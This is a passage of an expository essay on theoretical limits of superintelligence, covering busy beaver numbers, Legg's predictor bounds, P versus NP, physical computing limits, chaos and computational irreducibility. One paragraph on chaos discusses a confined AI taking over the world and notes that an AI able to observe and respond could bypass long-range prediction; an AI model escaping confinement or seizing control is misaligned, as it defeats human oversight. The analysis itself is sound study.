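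This limits what a superintelligence could prove from a fixed set of axioms, but not what it could print, since BB(215) is a whole number and some program with unlimited storage prints it. A superintelligence could adopt stronger axioms, but people would need a reason to trust those axioms. Stronger axioms also only move the limit. For example, BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine that remains unsettled even after adding to ZFC an axiom about extremely large infinite sets.

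### No program predicts every sequence

A similar argument shows that every predictor is wrong at every step on some computable sequence. A predictor p is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. For any such p, there is a sequence whose next bit is always 1 − p(previous bits), which is 1 if p guesses 0, and 0 if p guesses 1. This sequence is computable because a program can generate it by running p and flipping each guess.

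For example, suppose a predictor first predicts 0 and afterwards predicts that the last bit will repeat. The sequence that defeats it begins with 1. The predictor then predicts 1, so the next bit is 0. It then predicts 0, so the next bit is 1. The result is the simple alternating pattern 1 0 1 0 1 0 .... A better predictor would detect the alternation, but a different sequence would defeat it.

Random guessing does not avoid this limit. Legg points out that a program can estimate which bit p is less likely to guess and output that one, so p does no better than tossing a coin. AIXI weights programs by length, a method Ray Solomonoff devised for prediction. This method learns every computable sequence, so the diagonal argument shows that no program can carry it out exactly.

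Legg's main result is about how complex a good predictor has to be. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string or sequence. A million zeros have low complexity, because "print 0 a million times" is a short program. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. Changing the programming language alters these lengths by at most a constant.

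Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Any predictor p fails to learn the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what p predicts. Generating that sequence takes only p's code and a few instructions for flipping bits, so its complexity is at most slightly higher than p's. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have complexity above n, so p's own complexity can't be much below n.

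This limit applies to predictors that must succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity. A very simple predictor can still succeed on some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will eventually succeed on a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros forever.

Some predictors can learn everything up to complexity n, and Legg's example is only slightly longer than n bits. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever, much as the short halting program stored h. But above some value of n, which Legg puts at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms, no one can prove from those axioms that any particular predictor is this powerful. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through proofs until it found one and print the corresponding predictor, which would then be too simple to be that powerful.

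The sequences that require a complex predictor are very slow to generate. Legg shows that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence whose n-th bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to produce. But that predictor is also impractical, because before each guess it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. Real predictors have to answer quickly, so sequences that are much easier to generate can defeat them. If a predictor takes one second per guess, someone with a copy of it can generate a sequence that defeats it, spending barely more than one second on each bit.

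### Can a closed system improve itself?

Kolmogorov complexity has also been used to argue that an AI cut off from the outside world could not make itself more intelligent. A closed system has no inputs and no source of true randomness, so everything it eventually prints comes from the program it started with. The complexity of the output therefore cannot exceed that of the program by more than a constant.

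The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses this argument in his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, makes them compete, and prints the highest-scoring one. However intricate the winner looks, its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than the program's.

Yudkowsky says that a closed system can never increase in complexity, which is slightly too strong. If an observer stops the system at an arbitrary moment, a description of its state may have to include when that was. For a system that has run for a trillion steps, this adds about 40 bits. Such a small increase does not help the system much, and the argument against self-improvement can allow for it:

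1. A closed system cannot significantly raise its own complexity.
2. A program that decides halting for every program of up to n bits must have a complexity of at least about n. If it were much simpler, one could use it to build a program of under n bits that does the opposite of whatever it predicts, as Q does.
3. So a system that gains complexity can solve a wider range of problems, and a system that does not gain complexity cannot.
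4. So a closed system cannot improve itself.

Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but denies that step 3 follows. Step 2 sets an upper limit on what a system of a given complexity could achieve, and real systems may fall far short of it. He writes that he would "drop dead of shock" if a 500-state machine solved the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states.

Both halves of step 3 are false. Adding a million random bits to a chess program's files makes the program about a million bits more complex but no better at chess. Conversely, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. If the engineers had taken its random choices from a fixed pseudo-random generator, the trained program would be hardly more complex than the original code, because running that code again would reproduce it.

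Legg's theorem does not support the argument. It shows that a predictor must be complex to be reliable across a whole range of sequences, but not that complexity is enough. The predictor that comes close to the limit needs one particular number, and random bits of the same length would almost certainly be wrong.

A closed system that starts as a program of k bits can improve itself a great deal, but however long it spends doing so, it can never decide halting for all programs much longer than k bits.

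Letting a closed system take input from the world might not add much to the mathematics it can do. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes the answers to halting questions. An AI would need some reason to trust the light, because running a program can confirm that it halts but never that it runs forever. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI could gain mathematical ability beyond that of any closed system only if its environment were magical and the AI had been designed from the start to trust it. His claim is limited to mathematics. An AI still has to observe the world to learn facts about it, such as today's weather.

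### How high the ceilings are

A six-state machine takes only about 56 bits to specify, yet mathematicians have not determined whether some machines of this size halt. If a program of a trillion bits (125 gigabytes) tries to predict whether other programs halt, the halting theorem guarantees a failure only among programs of roughly a trillion bits or more. A superintelligence of that size could therefore be vastly better than people at predicting halting without contradicting the theorem.

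A system may never come close to the limit that computability sets. Yudkowsky guesses that even a civilisation that kept growing forever might never agree on a busy beaver number beyond the 15th or 20th, and surely not the 100th. Nobody has proved this. If Aaronson's conjecture is right, agreeing on BB(20) would take axioms beyond ZFC. But the next value to be determined is only BB(6), and no known theorem prevents a machine from finding and proving it. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody ever will, though partly as a joke about earlier predictions by Radó and Brady.

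## Do limits of time, energy and measurement bind more tightly?

In computability theory, a program may run for any number of steps. A real machine has limited time and energy and imperfect information about the world. These limits could stop a superintelligence long before it reached a question its program could never answer.

### Problems whose answers are easy to check

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps a problem requires grows with the size of the input. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time program can solve.

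The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers a program can check in polynomial time, given suitable extra information called a certificate. One example is deciding whether a given map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring countries always differ. A finished colouring is a certificate, because a checker only has to look at each border. A map of 50 countries has at most 144 pairs of neighbours, so a person could check a colouring in minutes. Finding one by trial and error could take far longer, because there are 3^50 ways to give 50 countries three colours, about 7 × 10^23, and trying them all at a billion a second would take over 20 million years.

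Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. Three-colouring a map is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time program can translate any instance of any other NP problem into a map that can be three-coloured exactly when the original answer is yes. A fast method for three-colouring would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. The problem is easy with two colours, because colouring one country determines the colours of its neighbours, then their neighbours and so on. Fast algorithms also exist for four colours.

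Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in late November 2026. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the two companies published independent proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, that month. This conjecture concerns calculations with addition and multiplication instead of yes-or-no questions, and proving it does not settle P versus NP. Three separately written proof checkers accepted Anthropic's proof, but no full review by human mathematicians had yet appeared. Scott Aaronson responded that, for the first time, he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

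### Hard problems with easy instances

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program correctly answers the three-colour question for every map. Like the halting theorem, this is a limit on answering a whole family of questions, so a program could still be fast on almost every map anyone cares about.

Engineers regularly solve large instances of NP-complete problems with programs called SAT solvers. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. For example, colouring a map with three colours can be written as a formula with three variables per country, such as "France is red", "France is green" and "France is blue". The formula is true only if every country has a colour and no neighbours share one. A solver guesses a variable's value and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it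 records the combination of guesses responsible and avoids it from then on. Modern solvers can handle some industrial formulas with millions of variables, although trying every combination would be infeasible with just 100 variables.

SAT solvers succeed because practical formulas tend to have structure they can exploit, but they can fail on much smaller formulas. One such formula, with only 420 variables, states that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes without sharing, which is obviously impossible. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the form of reasoning used by basic SAT solvers needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas as the number of pigeons grows. Solvers with built-in counting rules can refute them quickly. The difficulty of an instance therefore depends partly on the method, and a superintelligence might know better methods than ours.

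So a proof of P ≠ NP would limit the class of functions that a superintelligence can compute quickly. The time hierarchy theorem already sets such a limit for some harder problems, without any unproved assumption. A proof of P ≠ NP would not show which particular answers were out of reach. It would not even show that encryption is safe from a superintelligence, because encryption needs randomly chosen instances to be hard, and P ≠ NP guarantees only that hard instances exist.

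### Searching the Library of Turing

Exponential growth also features in an argument about whether anyone will build a superintelligence in the first place. The computer scientist Husfeldt (2015), in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek*, a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, imagines a "Library of Turing" that contains every possible program. He adapts the idea from a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a library of all possible books. His argument runs as follows:

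1. If thinking is computation, some volume in the library contains a program that answers questions just as Einstein would have.
2. Evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible problem-solver already. So another volume probably contains a program far more intelligent than any human, which Husfeldt calls the monster.
3. A computer that examined every volume in turn would eventually find the monster.
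4. But this would take far longer than the universe allows. The monster's existence is therefore no reason to expect that anyone will find it.

To illustrate step 4, Husfeldt considers a 23-character program that prints "Hello, world!". With an alphabet of 128 characters, there are about 2.5 × 10^27 possible programs of 13 characters. A computer that had examined a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than a fifth. There are about 10^21 times as many possible programs of 23 characters.

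Programmers nonetheless write "Hello, world!" in a few seconds. *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (Häggström, 2015) points out that anyone at a keyboard can reach any book in Borges's library by typing its first letter, then its second, and so on. Someone who knows the program they want only has to choose 23 characters in turn, rather than run 128^23 trials.

Nobody knows the text of a superintelligent program, so finding one requires some way to recognise progress. Evolution favoured progress because animals with slightly better brains tended to leave more descendants. Husfeldt accepts that evolution followed a path from simple brains to Einstein's, but says that we don't know how to recognise that path or follow it efficiently. Häggström, who is more hopeful, argues that the library of possible programs must have structure, because otherwise nobody could write useful programs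 at all. He adds that people could imitate evolution and also use their own intelligence to take larger steps. He agrees that P ≠ NP is likely but doesn't consider it a great obstacle, since a lot of useful work does not require fast solutions to NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP).

Machine learning is evidence for his view. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of just three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples. Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of adjustable numbers, because they need settings that work well on real data, not a method that finds perfect settings for every possible dataset. At each step, the training program calculates which small change to each number would reduce the error, then makes all the changes together. A network with a billion 16-bit numbers has 2^16,000,000,000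 possible settings, but training usually examines fewer than a million of them.

Husfeldt thought the turn from symbolic reasoning to statistical methods such as machine learning was an unlikely path to the monster. Progress since 2015 counts heavily against that remark. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct, though human researchers were also close to a solution. The result shows that a search can get a long way while examining only a tiny fraction of the library, though it doesn't prove that the same path leads to a superintelligence. Husfeldt admitted that he might be wrong, and that he was betting civilisation's future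 on the difficulty of a problem he could not define.

Husfeldt and Häggström also disagreed about simulating brains. Bostrom had written that, once scientists can simulate small pieces of brain tissue automatically, the rest is a matter of scaling. Husfeldt objected that scaling is the whole problem. Häggström replied that the work should grow roughly in proportion to the size of the brain, or as a low power of it, not exponentially. Husfeldt clarified in the comments that he was not claiming exponential growth. He estimated that if every neuron could affect every other, a billion computers would need a second to simulate one moment of a brain's activity. Another commenter objected that each neuron has only about 1,000 connections, which would reduce the work enormously. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) collects estimates ranging from 10^11 to 10^43 operations per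 second, depending mostly on how much detail inside each neuron matters.

Even if Husfeldt is right, his argument limits people's ability to find a superintelligent program, not what the program could output once found.

### How much computing physics allows

A superintelligence would have to run its own searches on physical hardware. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculates the maximum speed of any computer. To perform a logical operation, such as flipping a bit, a computer must change from one physical state to a clearly distinguishable one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this change, πħ/2E, where E is the energy available and ħ is a very small constant of nature. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second.

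One kilogram of matter has an energy of about 9 × 10^16 joules (E = mc²), which limits it to 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Running many processors in parallel doesn't raise this limit, because they have to share the energy. If a thousand processors share it equally, each runs a thousand times more slowly.

Lloyd stresses that nobody may ever build a machine that reaches this limit. In an ordinary laptop, almost all of the energy is in the mass of its particles and is not used for computing. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* accounts for gravity and gives maximums a thousand times lower for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing. Even the lowest of these figures is far beyond any existing computer.

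In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same reasoning to all the matter in the observable universe. He finds that it could have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, using about 10^90 bits of memory. He estimated that all the computers ever built had performed no more than roughly 2 × 10^31 operations as of about 2001.

Exhaustive search quickly uses up even this budget. Suppose the only way to find a secret string of bits is to try every possibility. Each extra bit doubles the number of trials. If each trial takes only one operation, a budget of 10^120 operations is enough to try every string of 398 bits (about 6.5 × 10^119 strings) but not every string of 399 (about 1.3 × 10^120). A string of 398 bits is about 50 characters of ordinary computer text. A million times as much computing would add only 20 bits. Quantum computers can use Grover's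 algorithm, which needs roughly the square root of the usual number of trials, so they would about double the length to 797 bits. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method of blind search does substantially better.

But a search is blind only when failed trials give no information about what to try next. There are more than 10^120 ways to colour a map of 252 countries with three colours, yet a SAT solver can usually find one in which no neighbours match, or prove that none exists, in moments. Whenever it finds that a combination of colours cannot work for a few neighbouring countries, it rules out the huge number of colourings that contain that combination.

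*Limits of the Technological Singularity (2020)* tests how much extra search helps in chess. The experimenters had the chess program Stockfish choose a move in each of 100 mid-game positions, repeatedly doubling the number of positions it could examine. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. The paper treats such diminishing returns as evidence that superintelligent machines would be only modestly better than people at planning. That inference is weak because the experiment varied only how much one program searched. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second, because it was much better at judging which positions were worth examining.

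Lloyd's figures limit the size of a superintelligence's outputs, which rules out some outputs that computability theory allows. For example, the sixth busy beaver number has vastly more than 10^120 digits, so a computer made of all the matter in the observable universe could not have printed them by now. The figures also limit how many candidates a blind search can check. But they don't rule out any text of ordinary length, because printing a page takes very few operations once the machine has computed what to print.

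### Pinball and the limits of prediction

Some predictions fail no matter how much computing power is available, because nobody can measure the present accurately enough. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows this for a simplified, frictionless pinball table. The ball bounces among three discs, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others.

Imagine two balls travelling side by side along almost the same path. Because the disc is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disc, the gap between them is at least 2L/R times as wide, where L is the distance between the discs and R is their radius. Here that is 2 × 5/2 = 5. If the initial gap is the width of an atom, it grows like this:

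| Bounces | Minimum gap between the paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces, the gap between the two balls' paths is wider than the radius of a disc, so one ball could hit the next disc in the centre while the other missed it. Better instruments cannot remove the uncertainty, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more precisely than this would make its velocity less certain, and the prediction would fail after a similar number of bounces.

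Systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially are called chaotic. In all of them, as AI Impacts notes, even much better measurement extends predictions only modestly. Quantum effects aside, measuring the pinball a million times more accurately would add only eight or nine bounces to the prediction. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* gives a similar result for a simple equation, x → x² − 1.9, applied once a second. With an initial error of a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast lasts about 49 seconds, and reducing the error a millionfold extends it to 74.

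This limits performance, but it limits people too, and they still achieve a great deal. A superintelligence could beat us at the many tasks where our forecasts fail for lack of knowledge or thought, and small advantages can matter even where chaos is strong. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* itself notes that a trader who can see five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market.

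Heninger concludes that you cannot plan a consistently successful strategy if you cannot predict the outcome. But he also describes how professional pinball players succeed by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at ramps that score points and return it. This keeps the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that the 12-bounce result therefore has no bearing on how good a player can get, and asked whether 13 bounces, or 1,200, would have changed the conclusion.

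Frequent correction can also work where long-range prediction fails. Suppose a player could measure the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course. In Heninger's model, an error of that size would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the player could correct it again. Engineers can similarly hold a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, upright by rapidly vibrating its pivot. Weather is harder to control. Detailed forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days, according to AI Impacts, but people can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds. Steering it for more than ten days would mean adjusting the seeding daily as new measurements came in.

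Chaos is therefore a much bigger obstacle to some plans than to others. AI Impacts dismisses stories in which a confined AI takes over the world by making one carefully chosen remark that sets off a long chain of events, because something along the chain would almost certainly be too chaotic to predict. An AI that could watch what happened and respond would not need to predict the whole chain in advance.

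The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, so people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts their conclusion. It points out that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma. It also argues that chaos narrows the gap between people and a superintelligence without closing it, because intelligence still gives some advantage in a chaotic world.

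The same limits apply to people trying to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its next output depends on where a pinball goes after twenty bounces, nobody can know that output in advance.

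## Can a problem be solvable while its solution is unpredictable?

Even perfect measurements would not make every output predictable, because someone can know all the rules that determine a result without knowing the result. Turing (1950) made this point in reply to Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing took up a variant of her objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines frequently surprised him, and he blamed the objection on the false assumption that a mind presented with a fact sees all of its consequences at once. The rules of chess, for example, determine whether White can always force a win, but nobody knows the answer.

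Turing admitted that some of his surprises came from hasty work, such as assuming the voltage in one place was the same as in another. A more careful engineer would have been surprised less often, so Turing's reply leaves open how much surprise a predictor could avoid with more care.

### Predicting what, and with what resources?

An output is unpredictable to someone who cannot reliably work it out before it appears, given the information, computing power and time they have. The same output can therefore be predictable to one person and unpredictable to another. Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried. Someone with a copy of the program could have worked out every output with a pencil, but doing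 so within two seconds would have taken a computer faster than the Manchester machine.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) defines predicting a machine as finding its result faster than the machine does. A newer computer can do this trivially, so the paper counts steps instead of seconds. Even the number of steps depends on the type of machine. To check whether a word reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape has to keep moving between the two ends, so its steps grow with the square of the word's length. A machine with two tapes can copy the word and read the copy backwards, so its steps grow only in proportion to the length. For 1,000 letters, the one-tape machine needs about a million steps and the two-tape machine a few thousand. Adding more tapes cannot reduce the steps much further, because a one-tape machine can do whatever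 a many-tape machine does in roughly the square of the number of steps.

It also matters whether people want to predict the answer to a problem, the method that will solve it, or the effects of using the solution.

People can predict an answer without foreseeing the method. Marxen and Buntrock found the right value of BB(5) in 1989, but nobody then could have described the proof that confirmed it 35 years later. Many mathematicians expected four colours to suffice for every map long before anyone proved it. Conversely, someone who sets a computer to factor a number by trying every divisor knows the method completely, but not the factors.

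People can also predict the effects of a solution they do not have. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) reproduces, Gödel considered a program that decides whether a given formula has a proof of length n. He wrote that if the number of steps grew only in proportion to n or n², a machine could replace all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. The mathematician would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. Gödel thought such a program entirely possible. Because the problem he described is NP-complete, such a program would mean that P = NP, and nobody yet knows whether he was right. Conversely, a chemist may know a new drug's exact formula and still be unable to predict what it will do to a patient.

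### No predictor beats every program

Suppose a predictor could find any program's output much faster than the program itself. The trick that defeated the halting tester H works here too: a program can run the predictor on itself and do the opposite. This time the argument needs a time limit, because otherwise the program might wait forever for a prediction:

1. Suppose a program P takes any program and its input and correctly predicts the output, using at most a hundredth of the steps that the program itself would take.
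2. Write another program, D, whose input is the text of a program. D uses P to predict what that program prints when its input is its own text, but gives P at most a million steps. If P predicts "yes", D prints "no". If P predicts anything else, or has not finished in time, D prints "yes".
3. Counting P's steps makes D slower than P alone. Suppose this overhead is at most tenfold, so that D always finishes within ten million steps.
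4. Run D on its own text. P must predict the result within a hundredth of ten million steps, which is 100,000. This is well within D's limit.
5. D therefore receives the prediction and prints something else, so P was wrong.

The argument does not rule out a predictor that is only slightly faster than the programs it predicts, because D's overhead might cancel out its speed advantage. Zwirn and Delahaye show that this leaves little room, since a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, cannot be made faster by more than a factor of about (log n)², where n is the length of the input. For an input of 1,000 symbols, that factor is about 100 using base-2 logarithms.

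This limit follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 with a similar contrarian program. The theorem shows that machines can solve more problems with sufficiently more time. Some yes-or-no problems have programs that take about n² × (log n)² steps on inputs of length n, but no program that takes at most a fixed multiple of n² steps. These problems are solvable, but no method can predict all their answers within a fixed multiple of n² steps, because that method would itself be a program that solves them that quickly.

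Other functions have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that, for some computable functions, any program can be replaced by another that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. For these functions, the running time of the best known program doesn't establish that a superintelligence would need as long.

All these theorems concern a program's performance over infinitely many inputs. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for a single output is always one that just prints it. But nobody can identify that program without already knowing the output or doing the work to find it.

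### No deadline for finding a proof

The time hierarchy theorem is about problems with a known time limit, but no program can calculate a time limit for proving theorems.

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If a sentence has a proof from these axioms, a computer can eventually find it by checking every string of symbols in order of length. It would be useful to know when to give up. That would require a computable function f such that every theorem of n symbols has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. No such function exists:

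1. Suppose f exists. Given any sentence of n symbols, calculate f(n), then check every string of up to f(n) symbols.
2. If one of the strings is a proof of the sentence, the sentence is a theorem. If none is, it is not a theorem. So this program decides which sentences Peano arithmetic can prove.
3. Whenever a program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, because the proof can go through the run step by step. If we assume that Peano arithmetic never proves that a program halts when it doesn't, the method in step 1 would decide the halting problem.
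4. That is impossible, so f does not exist.

Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, draws the same conclusion about first-order logic, the standard logic in which mathematicians state such axioms. Because first-order logic is undecidable, no computable function of a provable formula's size gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof.

There is a limit on how long the shortest proof of a theorem of a given length can be, though no program can calculate it for every length. There are only finitely many theorems of 100 symbols, each has a shortest proof, and one of these proofs is the longest. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (2014) expresses such a limit using busy beaver numbers. A program can search for a proof of a given sentence and halt when it finds one. If a proof exists, the program must halt within the busy beaver number of steps for its size, so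 the shortest proof cannot be longer than that.

Someone who gives a superintelligence a conjecture therefore has no general way to calculate how long a proof to allow for. But the theorem is about the worst cases, and the proofs people want may be much shorter. Pudlak calls it a "very distant goal" to show that a natural statement has no short proof in ordinary set theory. His examples include the four-colour theorem, for which mathematicians had found only long proofs. They could show that short proofs were impossible only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems.

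### How new axioms shorten proofs

The length of a proof also depends on the axioms, and Gödel found in 1936 that stronger axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. One example is a sentence S which states that S has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex symbols. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

The reasoning is the same as for Gödel's sentence G. If S had a proof that short, Peano arithmetic could also prove that S is false. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, S has no proof that short, and S is true.

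Peano arithmetic can also prove S, by checking every string shorter than a googolplex symbols and confirming that none is a proof of S. Every proof of S in Peano arithmetic has at least a googolplex symbols, far more than Lloyd's 10^120 operations could write out. But if we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument in the previous paragraph becomes a proof of S that is tiny by comparison, even when written out formally.

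Gödel stated his result for a series of systems, each dealing with more complicated objects than the one before. The first deals with numbers, the second also with sets of numbers, the third also with sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem's shortest proof has length n in one system but length greater than f(n) in the system before it. Gödel measured length by the number of steps, and he never published a proof. Other logicians proved the result for the number of symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for the number of steps.

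Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that such speed-ups arise easily. As Pudlak explains, adding any axiom A that a sufficiently strong system cannot already prove gives speed-ups that no computable function bounds. This is because, with A as an axiom, "A or B" has a very short proof for any sentence B. Without A, proving "A or B" can require as much work as proving B from the assumption that A is false, and no computable function bounds that work.

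People are unlikely to ask a superintelligence to prove "A or B" when A is already an axiom, but Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One states that in any long enough sequence of trees (branching diagrams like a family tree), where the k-th tree has at most k + 10 nodes, some tree fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove this, but the number of symbols in its shortest proof is at least the value of an exponential tower of a thousand 2s. The statement has a short proof in a system that also covers sets of numbers.

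New vocabulary can shorten proofs even if it adds no new theorems in the old language. Gödel–Bernays set theory extends ZFC with "classes", some of which are too large to be sets, but both systems prove the same statements about sets. Pudlak compares their proofs that no ZFC proof shorter than N symbols reaches a contradiction, where N is a tower of n 2s. When n is 5, N has 19,729 digits. The shortest such proof has length at most a fixed power of n in Gödel–Bernays, but at least a fixed (possibly small) power of N in ZFC.

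Pudlak finds these results "rather disturbing" for anyone trying to show that a famous problem is out of reach. Even if someone proved that P ≠ NP has no proof of practical length in ordinary set theory, adding a plausible axiom, such as the consistency of set theory, could make such a proof possible. So anyone forecasting what a superintelligence could prove would also have to predict which axioms and concepts it would use, and whether people would accept them.

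### Rule 90, rule 30 and Wolfram's conjecture

The results so far concern infinite families of programs or theorems, but the physicist Stephen Wolfram asks whether individual systems are unpredictable. One can calculate how a physical system behaves by simulating each step. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) conjectured that there is usually no quicker way. He calls systems with no such shortcut computationally irreducible.

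His favourite examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells that all change at once. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns a next colour to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black, and otherwise becomes white. Under rule 30, a cell takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, and otherwise copies its left neighbour. Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, they produce:

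| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut for finding a cell's colour from its step number and its distance, in cells, from the left end of the pattern. If the distance is odd, the cell is white. If it is even, the cell is black if every 1 in half the distance, written in binary, lines up with a 1 in the step number, also written in binary.

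At step 1,000, for example, the step number is 1111101000 in binary. The cell 16 places from the left end has a halved distance of 8, which is 1000 in binary. Its only 1 lines up with a 1 in the step number, so the cell is black. The cell 8 places from the end has a halved distance of 4, which is 100 in binary. Its 1 lines up with a 0, so the cell is white. Simulating the automaton up to this point would require working out the colours of about a million cells.

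Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30, whose instructions are about as simple, but that does not show that none exists. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that Wolfram doesn't seem to say whether irreducible systems have no shortcuts or just no known ones. Someone who looked at rule 90 without thinking of binary numbers might also have concluded that simulation was the only way to predict it.

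Even defining irreducibility is difficult. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) gives the intuitive idea that no formula leads directly to step n, so one has to go through all the earlier steps. Taken literally, this fails because a program could work out every row with black and white swapped, then swap the colours back in the last row. It would never produce the earlier rows themselves, but it would save no work. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore call an automaton irreducible if every program that finds its n-th row, for all n, must along the way produce data from which the earlier rows are easy to recover. They prove that no program can predict such an automaton faster than an efficient simulation, but they leave open whether any of the 256 elementary automata meets the definition.

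The evidence is stronger for rule 110, because Matthew Cook proved that it can imitate any Turing machine given the right starting row. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later showed that it can do this without an enormous loss of speed. A shortcut as powerful as rule 90's that worked for every starting row of rule 110 would therefore speed up all programs enormously, which the time hierarchy theorem forbids. Smaller savings, or a shortcut from one particular starting row, are still possible.

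Wolfram also applies the idea to people. In his book on the Wolfram Science website, he suspects that human trains of thought follow definite rules but are often irreducible. If he is right, one reason a superintelligence would be unpredictable already applies to us.

### Predicting without the details

Irreducibility concerns exact predictions, and people often want something less exact. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, which contains roughly 10^25 molecules. Each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet physicists can easily predict the air's pressure from its temperature and density.

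Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for similar simplifications of the elementary automata through coarse-graining. They divided the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell that kept only part of the block's information, and searched for a simpler automaton that correctly predicted the new cells.

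Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. One step of rule 128 corresponds to three steps of rule 146. A run of 21 black blocks between white blocks loses one block from each end at every step of rule 128, so it disappears after 11 of those steps, or 33 steps of rule 146. This prediction is exact, but it leaves out the smaller patterns that appear around the shrinking run.

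Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 exceptions, but they did not know whether it cannot be coarse-grained or whether they lacked the computing power to find a way.

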